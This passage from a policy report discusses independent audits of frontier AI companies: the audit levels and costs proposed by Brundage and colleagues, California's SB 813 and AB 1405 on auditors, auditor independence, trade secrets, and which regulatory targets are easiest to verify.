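Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. They roughly estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. One million dollars is 0.05% of the example developer's annual research budget.

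The last column of the table shows a serious problem for compute thresholds. Neither of the first two levels would reliably uncover a training run the company had concealed. Cloud bills could reveal some of these runs, but only those on rented chips.

Audits at these levels are better at checking whether a company did what it said. At level 2, auditors would repeat some of the company's safety tests, compare its written rules with records of its decisions, and confirm that the model they examined was the one customers received. They would also test a version without safeguards to see what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

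Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor might approve the public chatbot without examining an internal version that has wider permissions. Because models keep changing, each proposed certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when the company changes something important, such as the tools a model can use.

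### California's two laws on auditors

In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that prepare for such audits without requiring any. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to decide who can qualify as an "independent verification organization", an auditor with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire one, but a company might still want an audit because a court could consider it as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, if someone sued over harm from the model.

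AB 1405 (reproduced by CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor must disclose what it did not assess and any important gaps in its access. The auditor gives its report to the company, and neither is required to send it to the state.

Newsom's September executive order brought the work forward.

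| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for verification organisations (SB 813) | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the register of auditors (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |

The order, as the State of California published it, doesn't mention AB 1405's ban on audits by unregistered auditors, so the ban still seems to start in 2029.

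Auditors could be in demand before the register opens, since the governor's November recommendations and AB 1 both call for outside evaluators. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

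### Independence, trade secrets and skilled staff

Both California laws let a company pay its own auditor. SB 813 prohibits payment that depends on the result, but Brundage and colleagues don't think that is enough, because the auditor still wants the next contract. They want the industry to move away from direct payment. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, as quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), suggests using government money or a pooled fund instead. A pooled fund would work best if the state also assigned the auditors, as the November recommendations suggest it might.

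Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their fees. Few frontier auditors could stay below either threshold. An auditor that worked equally for the five leading labs, and for nobody else, would get 20% of its income from each.

AB 1405 bars people from auditing a company's work if they had significant responsibility for it as employees in the previous 12 months. Auditors also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final law has no such restriction, so an auditor could start negotiating as soon as the audit ends.

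Tighter rules would exclude people who are hard to replace, because many of those who understand frontier models have recently worked for the companies that make them or own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would prohibit lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" as a field in a letter opposing AB 1405. They said it lacked common procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complicated audits. They had a point, but companies have little reason to train auditors whom nobody has to hire. Starting with a few large developers and the first two levels of audit would create work for auditors without requiring hundreds of experts at once.

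The cost of supervision could also keep small auditors out. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the scheme. The final law lets the state recover reasonable costs through registration fees. If 50 auditors split $5 million a year equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, even with no clients.

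Trade secrets cause another dispute, since an auditor who works for several rivals could carry information from one to another. The business groups wanted auditors to have a duty of confidentiality, but the final text of AB 1405 dropped an earlier ban on disclosing confidential information, so companies will have to rely largely on contracts and professional rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining sensitive material on the company's premises and dividing it among auditors so that few people see all of it. These precautions are reasonable for model weights and training methods, but protecting trade secrets doesn't justify hiding an audit's main conclusions from the public or refusing to show an auditor the records needed to reach them.

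### The targets compared

| Target | Fact to establish | Best independent check now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | What a tool does in a hospital or bank | Visits, contracts and records of results | Many sites; criminals stay hidden |
| Models, by compute | Operations in a training run | Chip-hours from cloud operators | Companies' own chips and undeclared runs |
| Models, by capability | What the model can do | Tests by outsiders | Failure to find an ability doesn't rule it out |
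| Developers | Annual spending on AI research | Accounts, invoices and payroll | Dividing shared costs |
| Development process | How staff use unreleased models | Company logs, interviews and inspectors on site | The company controls nearly all the evidence |

A regulator can most easily check how known organisations use AI, followed by how much a large developer spends and the size of a declared training run on rented chips. A model's capabilities are harder to check, especially before release, and a developer's internal use of its models is hardest. This order is my judgement, because nobody has run all of these checks on the same companies and compared the errors.

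A rule whose trigger is easy to check can also impose a duty that is hard to check. A regulator could identify the example developer from its spending and confirm the size of its rented training run from a cloud bill, without entering the building. To find out whether staff had used the new model to design its successor during a waiting period, someone would have to read the logs and interview the researchers. If the legislature won't fund that work or make the company pay for it, it shouldn't expect the company to observe the waiting period.
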